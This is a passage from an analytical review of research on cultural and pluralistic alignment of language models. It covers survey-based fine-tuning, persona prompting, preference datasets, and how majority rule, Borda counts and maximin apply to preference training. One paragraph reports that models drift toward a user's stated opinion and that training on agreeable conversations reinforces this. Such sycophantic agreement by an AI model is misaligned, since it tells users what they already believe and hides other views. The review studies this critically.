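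Alignment rose for all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while variety fell sharply. The table gives the range over the models. The researchers trained each model twice, once on all 14 countries and once without the United States and Australia, and the "after" column covers both versions.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
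| Different options used per question | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 | 3.61 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |

Zhang, Xu and Zhang conclude that the models gained alignment by settling on the dominant answer and dropping the rest.

The diversity score is weak evidence of lost variety within any single country, because it compares only personas from different countries. A model with one stereotyped answer for each country could score well on it. The number of options used is a better sign, because a model that uses 1.07 options per question must give nearly all its Nigerian personas the same answer. The human figure of 3.61 is close to the average number of options available, so it means only that nearly every option had at least one taker.

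The fine-tuned models mostly settled on one answer, but they gave the most common human answer only about half the time. The claim that they settled on the majority's answer is therefore only partly right. On attendance at religious services, fine-tuned models tended to choose the most common of seven answers, which 39% of people gave. One version of the model Qwen3-4B instead favoured an answer that only 6% of people gave.

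A question about trust in people of another nationality is harder still to explain. Nearly all the fine-tuned models gave the answer "do not trust very much" for every persona. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that this option is a cautious choice because it is close to most people's answers. Among the people surveyed, 53.8% answered "trust somewhat", 26.9% "do not trust very much" and 15.4% the most distrustful option, which leaves 3.9% for complete trust. The expected similarity of each constant answer is then

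"trust somewhat": 0.538 + (0.039 + 0.269) × 2/3 + 0.154 × 1/3 ≈ 0.79

"do not trust very much": 0.269 + (0.538 + 0.154) × 2/3 + 0.039 × 1/3 ≈ 0.74.

"Trust somewhat" is both the most common answer and the median, and it earns the higher score. The models therefore converged on an answer that lowers their alignment score. The training data may be the reason. The researchers deliberately kept the training answers varied, and across all four-option questions each option was the right answer in 21% to 29% of the examples. If distrustful answers were more common in the training data than among the people in the test, the models could have learned to favour them.

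The alignment score also rewards uniform answers, for the same reason that the median is the best single guess under absolute error. A human diversity score of 37.9 means that two real respondents from different countries have an average similarity of 62.1. A model that copied the answers of random people from other countries would therefore score about 62 on alignment and be as diverse as real respondents. Llama-3, trained without the United States and Australia, scored higher on alignment, at 68.0, with a diversity of 10.6.

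Moreover, the researchers tested all the models at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model that had learned every share correctly would still give the same answer for all personas whose traits don't change which answer is most probable. The experiment therefore shows that the answers became flatter, but not whether the underlying probabilities did. Reading the fine-tuned models' probabilities would settle this.

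Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest a deeper cause, that fine-tuning can adjust only a narrow part of a model's internal activity, which leaves too little room to represent many different cultural profiles. To investigate, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the neurons on the original model's list were also on the fine-tuned model's list. This is evidence that fine-tuning changed how the models process the questions, but not that they lacked room to represent varied profiles. The researchers say that their analysis is not a rigorous causal test. The temperature and the training data are simpler candidate explanations.

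They also warn that fine-tuning harms groups that the models already serve badly. Their example is the Nigerian group with the lowest alignment, for which Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But after training on all 14 countries, alignment with this group rose for three of the six models. It fell for all six only when the training data left out the United States and Australia, which is odd if the dominance of Western answers causes the harm.

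### What naming a country achieves

Naming a country in a prompt is much cheaper than training a model. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested such prompts in July 2026 on four large models, all of which now have successors. They used 101 World Values Survey questions, 13 countries and three wordings of the prompt. For Egypt, for example, the user mentioned being from Egypt, asked the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how someone from Egypt would answer.

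The study measured the gap between the model's single answer and the country's distribution of answers, using the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation for unordered ones. Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the models. For Claude, it worked about as well as role-play.

| Model | Gap without a country | Gap when forecasting | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
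| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.270 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.291 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.283 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.293 | 6% |

Gemini's result covers only the 79% of forecasting questions to which it gave a usable answer. When the user merely mentioned their country, the change in the gap ranged from a 2% increase for Qwen to a 10% decrease for Gemini.

Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because one answer cannot match a divided population. In the example about trust in foreigners, even the best single answer has a Wasserstein gap of about 0.21. Some of GPT-5.4's gap of 0.270 must likewise come from disagreement among the people surveyed. The test also cannot detect whether a model understates disagreement within a country, because a single answer has no spread.

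The gains were largest where a country differs from the model's usual answers in a well-known way. GPT-5.4's forecasts came an average of 0.114 closer to the human distribution in the three Arabic-speaking countries, but only 0.010 closer in Britain. They improved most on religion and science. Wedgwood and colleagues found weaker results on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and failed to predict the high level of trust in China. A country's reputation seems to help the models more than anything they have learned about its institutions. Relying on reputation is risky when describing minorities, whose views are seldom part of it.

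Other studies also find that prompts move the averages only part of the way. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models with 63 questions in 11 languages. Naming a country improved the match more than asking in its language, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. On most topics the models gave fairly neutral answers.

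Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various actions are, in the languages used to survey each country. The model's answers differed less between Western and other countries than people's did, but slightly more among countries within each group. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people do, but it exaggerated the differences between countries on political violence. Vicario and colleagues averaged ten answers per question and language, so their results show how well the model reproduces differences between countries, but not disagreement within them.

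### Personas built from real respondents

If demographic traits predict values poorly, a prompt can describe the values directly. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built each persona from one real respondent's answers to the ten items behind Inglehart and Welzel's map, using a language model to turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". They then had the model answer 35 other survey questions as each persona and averaged its answer probabilities over all personas from a country. The disagreement among personas therefore comes from the survey rather than from the model's representation of the country.

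Researchers tested 12 models on ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map. For most pairs of model and country, value personas predicted the average answers better than naming the country or describing people's demographic traits. The improvement was largest for countries the models otherwise predict badly, such as Ghana. A small number of personas produced most of the improvement.

The model predicted better from personas whose sentences discouraged it from drawing wider conclusions, for example that a person who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything. Otherwise, it filled in the rest of a stereotype.

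Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature increases the spread, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction. If pₖ is the model's probability for option k and rₖ is that option's number on the scale, the corrected probability is proportional to

pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β × rₖ).

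Here T is the temperature, and β is whatever value restores the original average. This β is unrelated to the one in preference training. Suppose a model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 2%, 90%, 7% and 1%.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 90% | 7% | 1% | 2.07 |
| Temperature of 2 | 10% | 65% | 18% | 7% | 2.22 |
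| Temperature of 2, corrected | 14% | 68% | 14% | 4% | 2.07 |

For each question, the researchers chose the temperature using the human answers to the other questions. This calibration brought the spread of the simulated answers much closer to that of the human answers but left the error in the averages exactly the same.

The calibration corrects the amount of disagreement but doesn't show who disagrees. In the example, it raises option 1 from 2% to 14% because people's answers usually vary more than the model's, without any new information about the people who choose that option. It needs individual survey answers from the country, so it can extend an existing survey to new questions but cannot replace one. It adjusts only the calculated shares, so a chatbot's replies to its users stay the same.

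### Turning survey answers into training data for advice

Survey answers are too short to train a chatbot to give advice, so *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to expand them. The answers come from the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which cover 156,658 people in 92 countries. *PLURAL* keeps the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live. For each respondent and group of questions, the model wrote requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the respondent's answers and one that contradicts them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the reply that fits the respondent's answers advises against it.

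The published data set contains about 500,000 of these comparisons from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. To check whether the conversion preserved disagreement within countries, the researchers measured how far apart respondents were before and after it. In the five countries they examined, the two distributions of distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance.

They then used DPO, with β at 0.1, to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award equal or merit-based bonuses, and had another language model score the replies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. They compared these scores with those from GLOBE, an older study of middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three countries in between.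 Even for India, the error fell only from 1.30 points to 0.94.

The five trained models were also far too alike. The average difference between countries' reference profiles was 0.494 points, but the average difference between the models' profiles was only 0.089, or 18% of that. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone retained 23% of the difference between countries, or 30% after a second pass through the data. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all the models share. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile would show how much of its gain is specific to India.

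Agarwal and colleagues also showed people in three countries pairs of replies and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Indian participants chose the trained model's reply over the original model's with probability 0.72, and Japanese participants with probability 0.71. In Brazil the probability was 0.58, which chance could explain. The conditions were favourable because the researchers used the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most.

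None of these tests measures disagreement within a country. The automatic test compares a model's average with a country's average, and the human test covers typical values. One Japanese participant said that Japanese society values harmony but that they personally care more about individual expression. A model could pass both tests and never give advice that suits this person. To account for such people, PLURAL preserves minority views in its data, but whether those views survive training has not been tested.

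### Preferences that no candidate reply can reveal

Preference data usually come from people choosing among replies written by a model. If every reply reflects similar values, the choice reveals nothing about people with other values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for the Community Alignment data set, which researchers at Meta first released in 2025.

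The study began with a survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help with a wedding toast. For most requests, the replies differed along one of the two dimensions of Inglehart and Welzel's map. Participants could choose a reply from either end of that dimension, a balanced reply, or a Llama model's default reply.

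The results were similar in all five countries. Preferences centred on the balanced replies but varied widely from person to person, and the map's dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. The 21 models given the same requests produced a much narrower range of replies. In English, these replies almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the region that the models' replies covered.

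The analysis exaggerates this contrast because its main results leave out every case in which a participant chose the default reply, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The default usually leaned the same way as the other models, so including those choices moves people closer to the models on self-expression, though many still preferred the opposite values.

The other feature is the small number of choices per person. If the requests were divided evenly between the two dimensions, an American's score on one of them is an average of only about three choices. Someone who picked at random among replies scored 0, 0.5 and 1 would get an average with a standard deviation of

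0.41 / √3 ≈ 0.24,

so much of the visible variety among people could be chance. A model's score averages about 21 requests and naturally varies less. Chance does not explain, however, why the models all lean in one direction.

The results on candidate replies do not depend on those scores. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, averaged over the models, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. If every request had the same chance of a traditional reply, 15% for a set of four would mean about 4% for a single reply, because

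1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15.

At that rate, a set would need about 23 independent replies to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the model write four replies together and asked it for replies that "represent diverse values". These sets had a 60% chance of including a traditional reply and a 53% chance of including one with survival values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

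Models trained to favour one of the four values using sets of independently written replies beat the original model on that value only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Models trained on the more varied sets won about 70% to 90% of the time.

These experiments show that training can detect a preference once the candidate replies differ on it, but they do not establish how much variety is needed. The judge was a language model that always chose the reply closest to one value, so the experiments do not show that a model trained on a divided population's choices would keep the minority's preference.

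The Community Alignment data set contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries, who judged candidate replies generated with the new method. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. Most earlier preference data sets have only one judge per prompt, so a disputed reply looks the same as one that everybody likes.

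### From survey questions to conversations

Most of the evidence on flattening comes from multiple-choice questions, which are still the usual test for newer methods. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, evaluates its method of modelling answer distributions on 2,088 such questions from GlobalOpinionQA. This format differs from ordinary use in ways that can make a model's answers look flatter or more varied than its users would find them.

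A person who asks a chatbot about divorce usually gets several paragraphs, which can describe more than one view, rather than one of four survey options. A model that always picks "unacceptable" in a survey might therefore still explain the case for divorce in a conversation. A model could also reproduce the survey shares perfectly and still give nearly everyone the same advice, because calculating shares and writing a reply are different tasks.

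The two studies that examined longer replies suggest that flattening is not just a product of the survey format. Agarwal and colleagues found too little difference between countries, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a narrow range of values in replies to everyday requests. Both studies used language models to score the replies and reduced values to a few dimensions. The model that scored replies in the Community Alignment study agreed with human labels on 80% to 91% of the survey's replies, depending on the language and dimension. It is accurate enough to detect a strong common leaning, but it could miss finer differences.

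Country differences in surveys may also be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions clearly separate countries on questions about God, abortion and national pride, but they hardly separated the same kinds of countries when people chose among chatbot replies about travel, writing or public speaking. A developer who tuned a model to Indian survey averages might make its replies to such requests more traditional for everyone in India, even though Indians differed from each other about as much as Americans did.

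A narrow range of replies can still be popular. Americans chose the default Llama reply more often than all the alternatives combined, perhaps because it was clearer or more helpful and not because of its values. But researchers could not tell from an average satisfaction score whether the model would also produce replies that suited the people who rejected that one. They would have to sample many replies to the same request, compare their range with the range that people in the country prefer, and check who is left without a suitable reply.

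## Choosing one response or rule for a divided population

Suppose 60% of a country's adults think couples should have to wait a year before divorcing, and 40% think they should not. Even if nobody disputes these percentages, a legislator still has to vote on a bill to introduce the wait, and a developer still has to decide what a chatbot will tell people who ask whether the wait is a good idea.

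The legislator has to choose one outcome because the law would apply to every couple, and this may justify overriding the 40%. The developer can give different people different answers, or explain both views to the same person, so the need for a single rule does not justify leaving the 40%'s view out of a conversation.

Some decisions about chatbots bind everyone. If a developer forbids a chatbot to help people hide money from a spouse, the rule applies to every user, whatever they think of it. A default setting is less binding because users can change it, though many never will.

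Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, propose an order for handling conflicting values, disagreement and missing information. Hard limits on safety, legality and privacy come first. Next, if the model lacks information that would change the right response, it should ask the user, decline to answer or refer the matter to someone else. Stable disagreement about values then calls for presenting several positions, adapting to the user's context or letting the affected people take part in the decision. The researchers wrote 91 test prompts and gave them to four models, and only 13.7% of the responses dealt properly with these problems. They picked hard cases, so the figure does not apply to ordinary requests.

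### Three ways to answer people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways for a model to be pluralistic, each of which treats the opponents of the wait differently.

| Aim | Reply to a question about the wait | Where the view of the 40% appears |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Explains both views | In every reply |
| Distributional pluralism | Supports the wait 60% of the time and opposes it 40% of the time | In 40% of replies |
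| Steerable pluralism | Argues from the perspective the user asks for | In replies to users who ask for it |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They don't specify how large a swath must be. A developer who required 45% support would leave the opponents of the wait out of the response.

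A low threshold can make a rare view look common. Suppose that a few people, too few to change the rounded percentages, want to ban divorce. A response with one paragraph for each of the three positions would give them a third of the space. This false balance does more harm on factual questions, where a reader might conclude that experts are divided when they are not. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. Giving the shares as well as the arguments would keep the 40% visible without making supporters of a ban look like a third of the country.

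Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but strange as a way of giving advice. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, explain it with an opinion that 70% of a population holds, which the model should then express 70% of the time. In the country with the 60–40 split, two neighbours who ask about the wait would get opposite answers with probability

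2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Chance alone would decide which answer each neighbour got, and neither would learn that the other view exists.

A model that copies the distribution of people's opinions also copies their errors and abuse. If 5% of people believe that a certain poison is harmless, the model would give about 50,000 dangerous answers to a million questions about it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but then it no longer matches the population. The developer also has to choose which population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries.

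Steerable pluralism serves the 40% well if they say what they want. An opponent of the wait who needs arguments for a debate should get good ones. But a user who only asks whether the wait is a good idea has given the model no perspective to follow, so its default reply must be based on another principle.

Steering a model can also confirm a user's prejudices. A man who believes that women divorce out of greed could ask for marriage advice from that perspective and get it. Developers therefore have to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and Ziems and colleagues warn that these decisions can silence marginalised views. They also warn of personal echo chambers, in which a model reinforces what each user already believes.

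Models can drift towards a user's opinion without being asked. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compared models' replies with the opinions expressed in Reddit discussions. The replies covered fewer of those opinions when the prompt revealed the user's own. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) attributes such agreement to training on human preferences, and argues that it reinforces itself because conversations with agreeable models supply the preference data for later ones. Someone who tells a model they oppose the wait might therefore never see the case for it, even if the model explains both sides to other users.

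A chatbot can combine the three aims by explaining both views by default, arguing for one on request, and reporting the 60–40 split when someone asks what people in the country think. Training may already push models roughly this way. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment training makes a model's answers longer and more alike, partly because one answer now includes points that the model would previously have spread over several. Answers can therefore become less varied without leaving out views.

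### Measuring and training the range of views

A response that mentions both sides can still leave one side feeling misrepresented. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore recruited 1,208 Americans to judge how well models represented their views. Each participant wrote down their view on three of 60 contested questions, rated the replies of eight models from 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used these votes to group people by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave the reply an average rating of at least 4.

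The score is the share of viewpoints that a reply covers. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights viewpoints by popularity and would give the same reply 0.66. On the divorce question, a reply that satisfied only the supporters of the wait would score 0.50 unweighted and 0.60 weighted.

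The eight models, all of which now have successors, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, so a typical reply covered a little over two of about six viewpoints. Taking the best reply from any of the eight models for each viewpoint raised the score to only 0.687. On the weighted score, the models averaged 0.48, below the 0.524 for satisfying only the largest group, so replies often failed that group too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a viewpoint may still disagree about whether a reply represents it.

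Models with higher coverage also tended to seem more politically slanted to other raters. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, but chance could easily produce that with only seven models. Still, a reply could be neutral and have low coverage. For example, a bland reply that the wait "depends on the couple" would avoid offending either side without representing either side's view.

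Developers can train a model to cover more views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response scores higher if it matches a larger share of the reference views, avoids repetition and follows a set format. Each view in the response can match only one reference view, so a vague sentence cannot count as a match for several.

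In the main test, another model judged whether a response implied each reference view. A small Qwen model scored 27.2 when prompted for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without such a prompt. The trained model also beat a much larger open model from OpenAI.

However, a language model wrote the reference views and people then reviewed them. The trained model therefore learned to cover a list of plausible views, which may differ from the views that people in any particular country hold. The score also doesn't penalise a response for including a distinct view that isn't on the list. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity, the share of a response's views that people support, alongside coverage. A response that explained both views on the wait and added three that nobody holds would have perfect coverage but a validity of 2/5.

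### What researchers have and have not tested

Wu and Bodhwani also mapped the research up to October 2026. Of 70 related works, 29 pursued one of the three aims and checked their results against identifiable people. The table counts those 29 papers by aim and by whose opinions they used. The entries add up to 38 because some papers count more than once.

| | Population as a whole | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
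|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The four Overton papers are those by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Mundada and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues, and *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), which compares models' open-ended writing with individual people's. None of the four compares coverage between countries or tests it separately for groups such as Muslims or young people, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested it only in the United States. This is a serious gap for anyone using a country's survey data to build a chatbot, because a position can be marginal in one country and common in another, and a single list of reasonable views would then be wrong for one of them.

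The zeros do not prove that nobody has done such work, because one coder assigned the papers under strict rules. The zero for steerable pluralism depends heavily on those rules, since a request to argue from a certain perspective often names no population. Wu and Bodhwani propose filling the Overton gap by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting the views in each, and recording which views each group considers defensible. Researchers could then tell which views have support in every group and which have support only in some.

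### The case for majority rule

The legislator cannot use any of these methods to decide on the bill. Majority rule would introduce the wait. The best-known argument for majority rule is the mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 proof that it is the only way of deciding between two options that meets three conditions. Anonymity requires that it make no difference who cast which vote. Neutrality requires that the rule treat both options alike. Positive responsiveness requires that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

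Suppose 100 people split 50–50 between the wait and "no wait". If the wait won, neutrality would require "no wait" to win when everybody switched sides. But the count would still be 50–50 after the switch, so anonymity would require the same result. The only consistent result is a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one extra vote for the wait breaks the tie in its favour and further votes keep it ahead, so it wins with 60 votes.

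Goodin and List (2006), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, consider these conditions compelling when there are two options and extend the argument to plurality rule when there are more. The theorem is a good reason to use majority rule if the aim is to treat voters and options equally. It does not show that a question should be put to a vote, and the three conditions do not account for how much people care.

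The Marquis de Condorcet gave a different argument in 1785, that majorities tend to be right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns a choice between two options by voters who are competent and independent. In the simplest case, each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and one voter's error makes another's no more likely. If the chance is 0.55, a majority of three people is right with probability

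0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57.

If each voter is independently right with probability 0.55, the probability that the majority is right is about 0.84 for 101 voters and above 0.99 for 1,001. It approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right with probability 0.45 instead, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong.

The Condorcet jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Dietrich (2008) states it for two alternatives, exactly one of which is objectively correct. Whether a waiting period before divorce leads more couples to reconcile is such a question. Whether the state should make unhappy couples wait is also a question of values, and people who think such questions have no correct answer cannot use the theorem for them. People who think there is a correct answer would still need a reason to believe that voters are more likely than not to find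 it.

Even on facts, the assumptions are demanding. If 1,000 independent people who are each right with probability 0.55 split 600 to 400, the odds that the majority is right are

(0.55 / 0.45)²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1,

assuming even odds beforehand. No sensible person would be that confident because of a 60–40 poll. Real voters read the same newspapers and attend the same schools, so they share errors. Dietrich argues that no single notion of probability justifies both competence and independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace the assumptions with more defensible ones and reach a more modest conclusion, that large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups.

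### What the count of votes leaves out

Suppose that people could rate from 0 to 10 how well three versions of the law would suit them.

| Law | The 60% | The 40% | Average | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 12 months | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Wait of 3 months | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| No wait | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 5 |

The 60% prefer the long wait to both other laws, so it wins any majority vote. But compared with no wait, it gives each of them only three more points and each of the others six fewer. Because votes don't record how strongly people prefer each law, the minority can lose more in total than the majority gains.

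One lost vote may be tolerable if people can expect to win others. Imagine ten laws, each with a 60–40 split. If people's opinions on them are unconnected, the chance of being in the minority all ten times is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. If the same 40% dissent every time, they lose all ten votes. A religious or ethnic minority can be in this position for generations, and has little reason to regard the votes as a fair way of settling disagreements. (Losses can also rotate so that most people lose most votes, which is Anscombe's paradox.)

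Another objection is that individuals have rights that no majority may override. Many people believe, for example, that no majority, whether 60% or 99%, may force someone to stay married to a violent spouse. On this view, the person's claim does not have to outweigh the majority's wishes, because the matter was never the majority's to decide. But people also disagree about which rights exist. If a court settles that, a few judges decide in place of the majority, while leaving it to voters lets the majority override the minority again.

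### Other rules and their costs

A supermajority rule requires more than half of the votes, such as two thirds. A proposal to introduce the wait would then fail with 60% support. But if the country already had the wait and 60% wanted to abolish it, the rule would keep it. A supermajority rule protects the existing law, so it helps a minority only if they prefer that law. In May's terms, it gives up neutrality. This can be sensible for changes that are hard to reverse, but it lets just over a third of voters block a reform that everyone else wants, and a minority of 10% is still too small to block anything.

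The maximin rule chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest. In the table, that is the three-month wait, which neither group rates below 6. No wait at all has the highest average rating, so majority rule, maximin and the average each select a different law. Maximin protects small groups, but it does not take group size into account. If the dissenters were 1% of the country instead of 40%, it would still choose the three-month wait, and 99% of people would each give up two points. The result also depends on how the analyst divides people into groups, and on whether one person's 6 means the same as another's.

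Proportional rules give each side influence according to its size. For a law with a number in it, they could average people's wishes. If 60% want 12 months and 40% want none, the result is

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 0 = 7.2 months.

Averaging people's answers rewards exaggeration. If the 60% who want 12 months all claimed to want 20, and the other 40% wanted none, the average would be 12. Many laws also contain no number to average, and some choices, such as whether to build a bridge, have no middle option. A lottery that gave the majority's option a 60% chance would work for any question, but few people would accept a divorce law chosen by lot. Over ten decisions, a proportional rule could let the majority prevail on six and the minority on four. That would help a permanent minority most, provided that the questions matter about equally and the resulting laws fit together.

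Deliberation is meant to change the options or people's views before anyone votes. Supporters of the wait might explain that they want to prevent rash decisions, and opponents that they fear for people with violent spouses. A wait with an exemption for violence might then satisfy most of both groups, even though no survey had offered it. Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that deliberation and education have a role in reaching correct decisions under their version of the jury theorem, whereas the classical version seems to make them unnecessary. But deliberation takes time, and although a few hundred people can discuss a law for several weekends, a whole country cannot. Confident speakers may also sway the rest. If disagreement remains, the group still needs one of the other rules.

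### Preference training is already a voting rule

Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences have chosen a rule for combining conflicting preferences, often without saying so. In the standard procedure, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to favour high-scoring replies. The reward model has no data on who made each comparison, so it has to combine everyone's preferences into one score.

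Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this procedure ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

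With two replies, the Borda winner is simply the majority's choice. With three, it need not be. Suppose that one reply defends the wait, another opposes it well, and a third opposes it clumsily. The 60% prefer the defence, then the good opposing reply, then the clumsy one. The 40% prefer either opposing reply to the defence, and the good one to the clumsy one. The Borda counts are

defence: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

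good opposition: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

clumsy opposition: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2.

The good opposing reply wins because everyone prefers it to the clumsy one, even though 60% of people prefer the defence to both. Without the clumsy reply, the defence would win by 0.6 to 0.4. So the outcome depends on which candidate replies the developer happened to generate, even if nobody changes their mind. A narrow range of candidate replies, which the Community Alignment data set was built to widen, can therefore affect who wins the vote as well as limit variety.

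The majority could also win by misreporting its preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer the clumsy opposing reply to the good one, the good reply's count would fall to 0.4 and the clumsy reply's would rise to only 0.5, so the defence would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate replies may therefore have a reason to give false answers.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. The researchers imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poor students pay for college. Training on the users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. The majority then has a little less to read, but the other students may lose their chance to afford college.

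The researchers also proved that no algorithm can always solve this problem using comparisons alone. The earlier table of ratings shows why. If the 40% had rated the 12-month wait at 5 instead of 2, they would still have ranked the three laws in the same order, so every comparison would have been the same. But the average rating of the 12-month wait would have risen from 5.6, the lowest of the three, to 6.8, the highest.

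Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some people had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless, with no labels to show which was which. One version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the replies themselves, compared with 89% and 77% when it was trained on only one kind of judgement. The lower figure showed that the mixed data contained a disagreement. A reply that defends the wait should likewise get a wide range of scores.

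The researchers then ranked replies by nearly the lowest score in their predicted range, and tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. With standard training, the model ranked the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The new method cut that to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method is close to maximin and has the same weakness. If one person in a hundred strongly objects to any defence of the wait, the chatbot may stop defending it.

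Combining raters' judgements before training also has a drawback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the majority's verdict about each reply with training that kept the raters' disagreement. Keeping the disagreement reduced toxic output by roughly 53% more than using the majority's verdict. This result concerns toxicity and does not show that the model represented minority opinions better.

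If training has to follow some voting rule, developers could choose it openly and give their reasons. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mention two methods that partly do this. MaxMin-RLHF applies the maximin rule to groups of users, and Collective Constitutional AI collects principles for a model from members of the public. Neither had been tested to see whether the resulting model represents more views. Wu and Bodhwani add that even treating all perspectives equally is less neutral than it sounds. If an analyst splits the opponents of the wait into two camps and gives each perspective equal weight, the opponents' influence rises from a half to two thirds.

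Users and critics can argue about a published rule and ask for a different one, which is hard to do when the rule is a side effect of how the developer fitted a reward model. Even an openly chosen rule would be imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents Kenneth Arrow's proof that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of them, the condition at issue in the clumsy reply example, is that the collective ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

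### Whether survey opinion should bind anyone

All these rules rely on people's opinions, and some critics object that a majority can be wrong about what is right. Majorities have supported slavery and denied women the vote, and an accurate survey at the time would not have justified either. A legislator who votes for the wait only because 60% favour it has not considered whether the wait is just. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to say whether they are describing opinion or deciding how a system should act on it.

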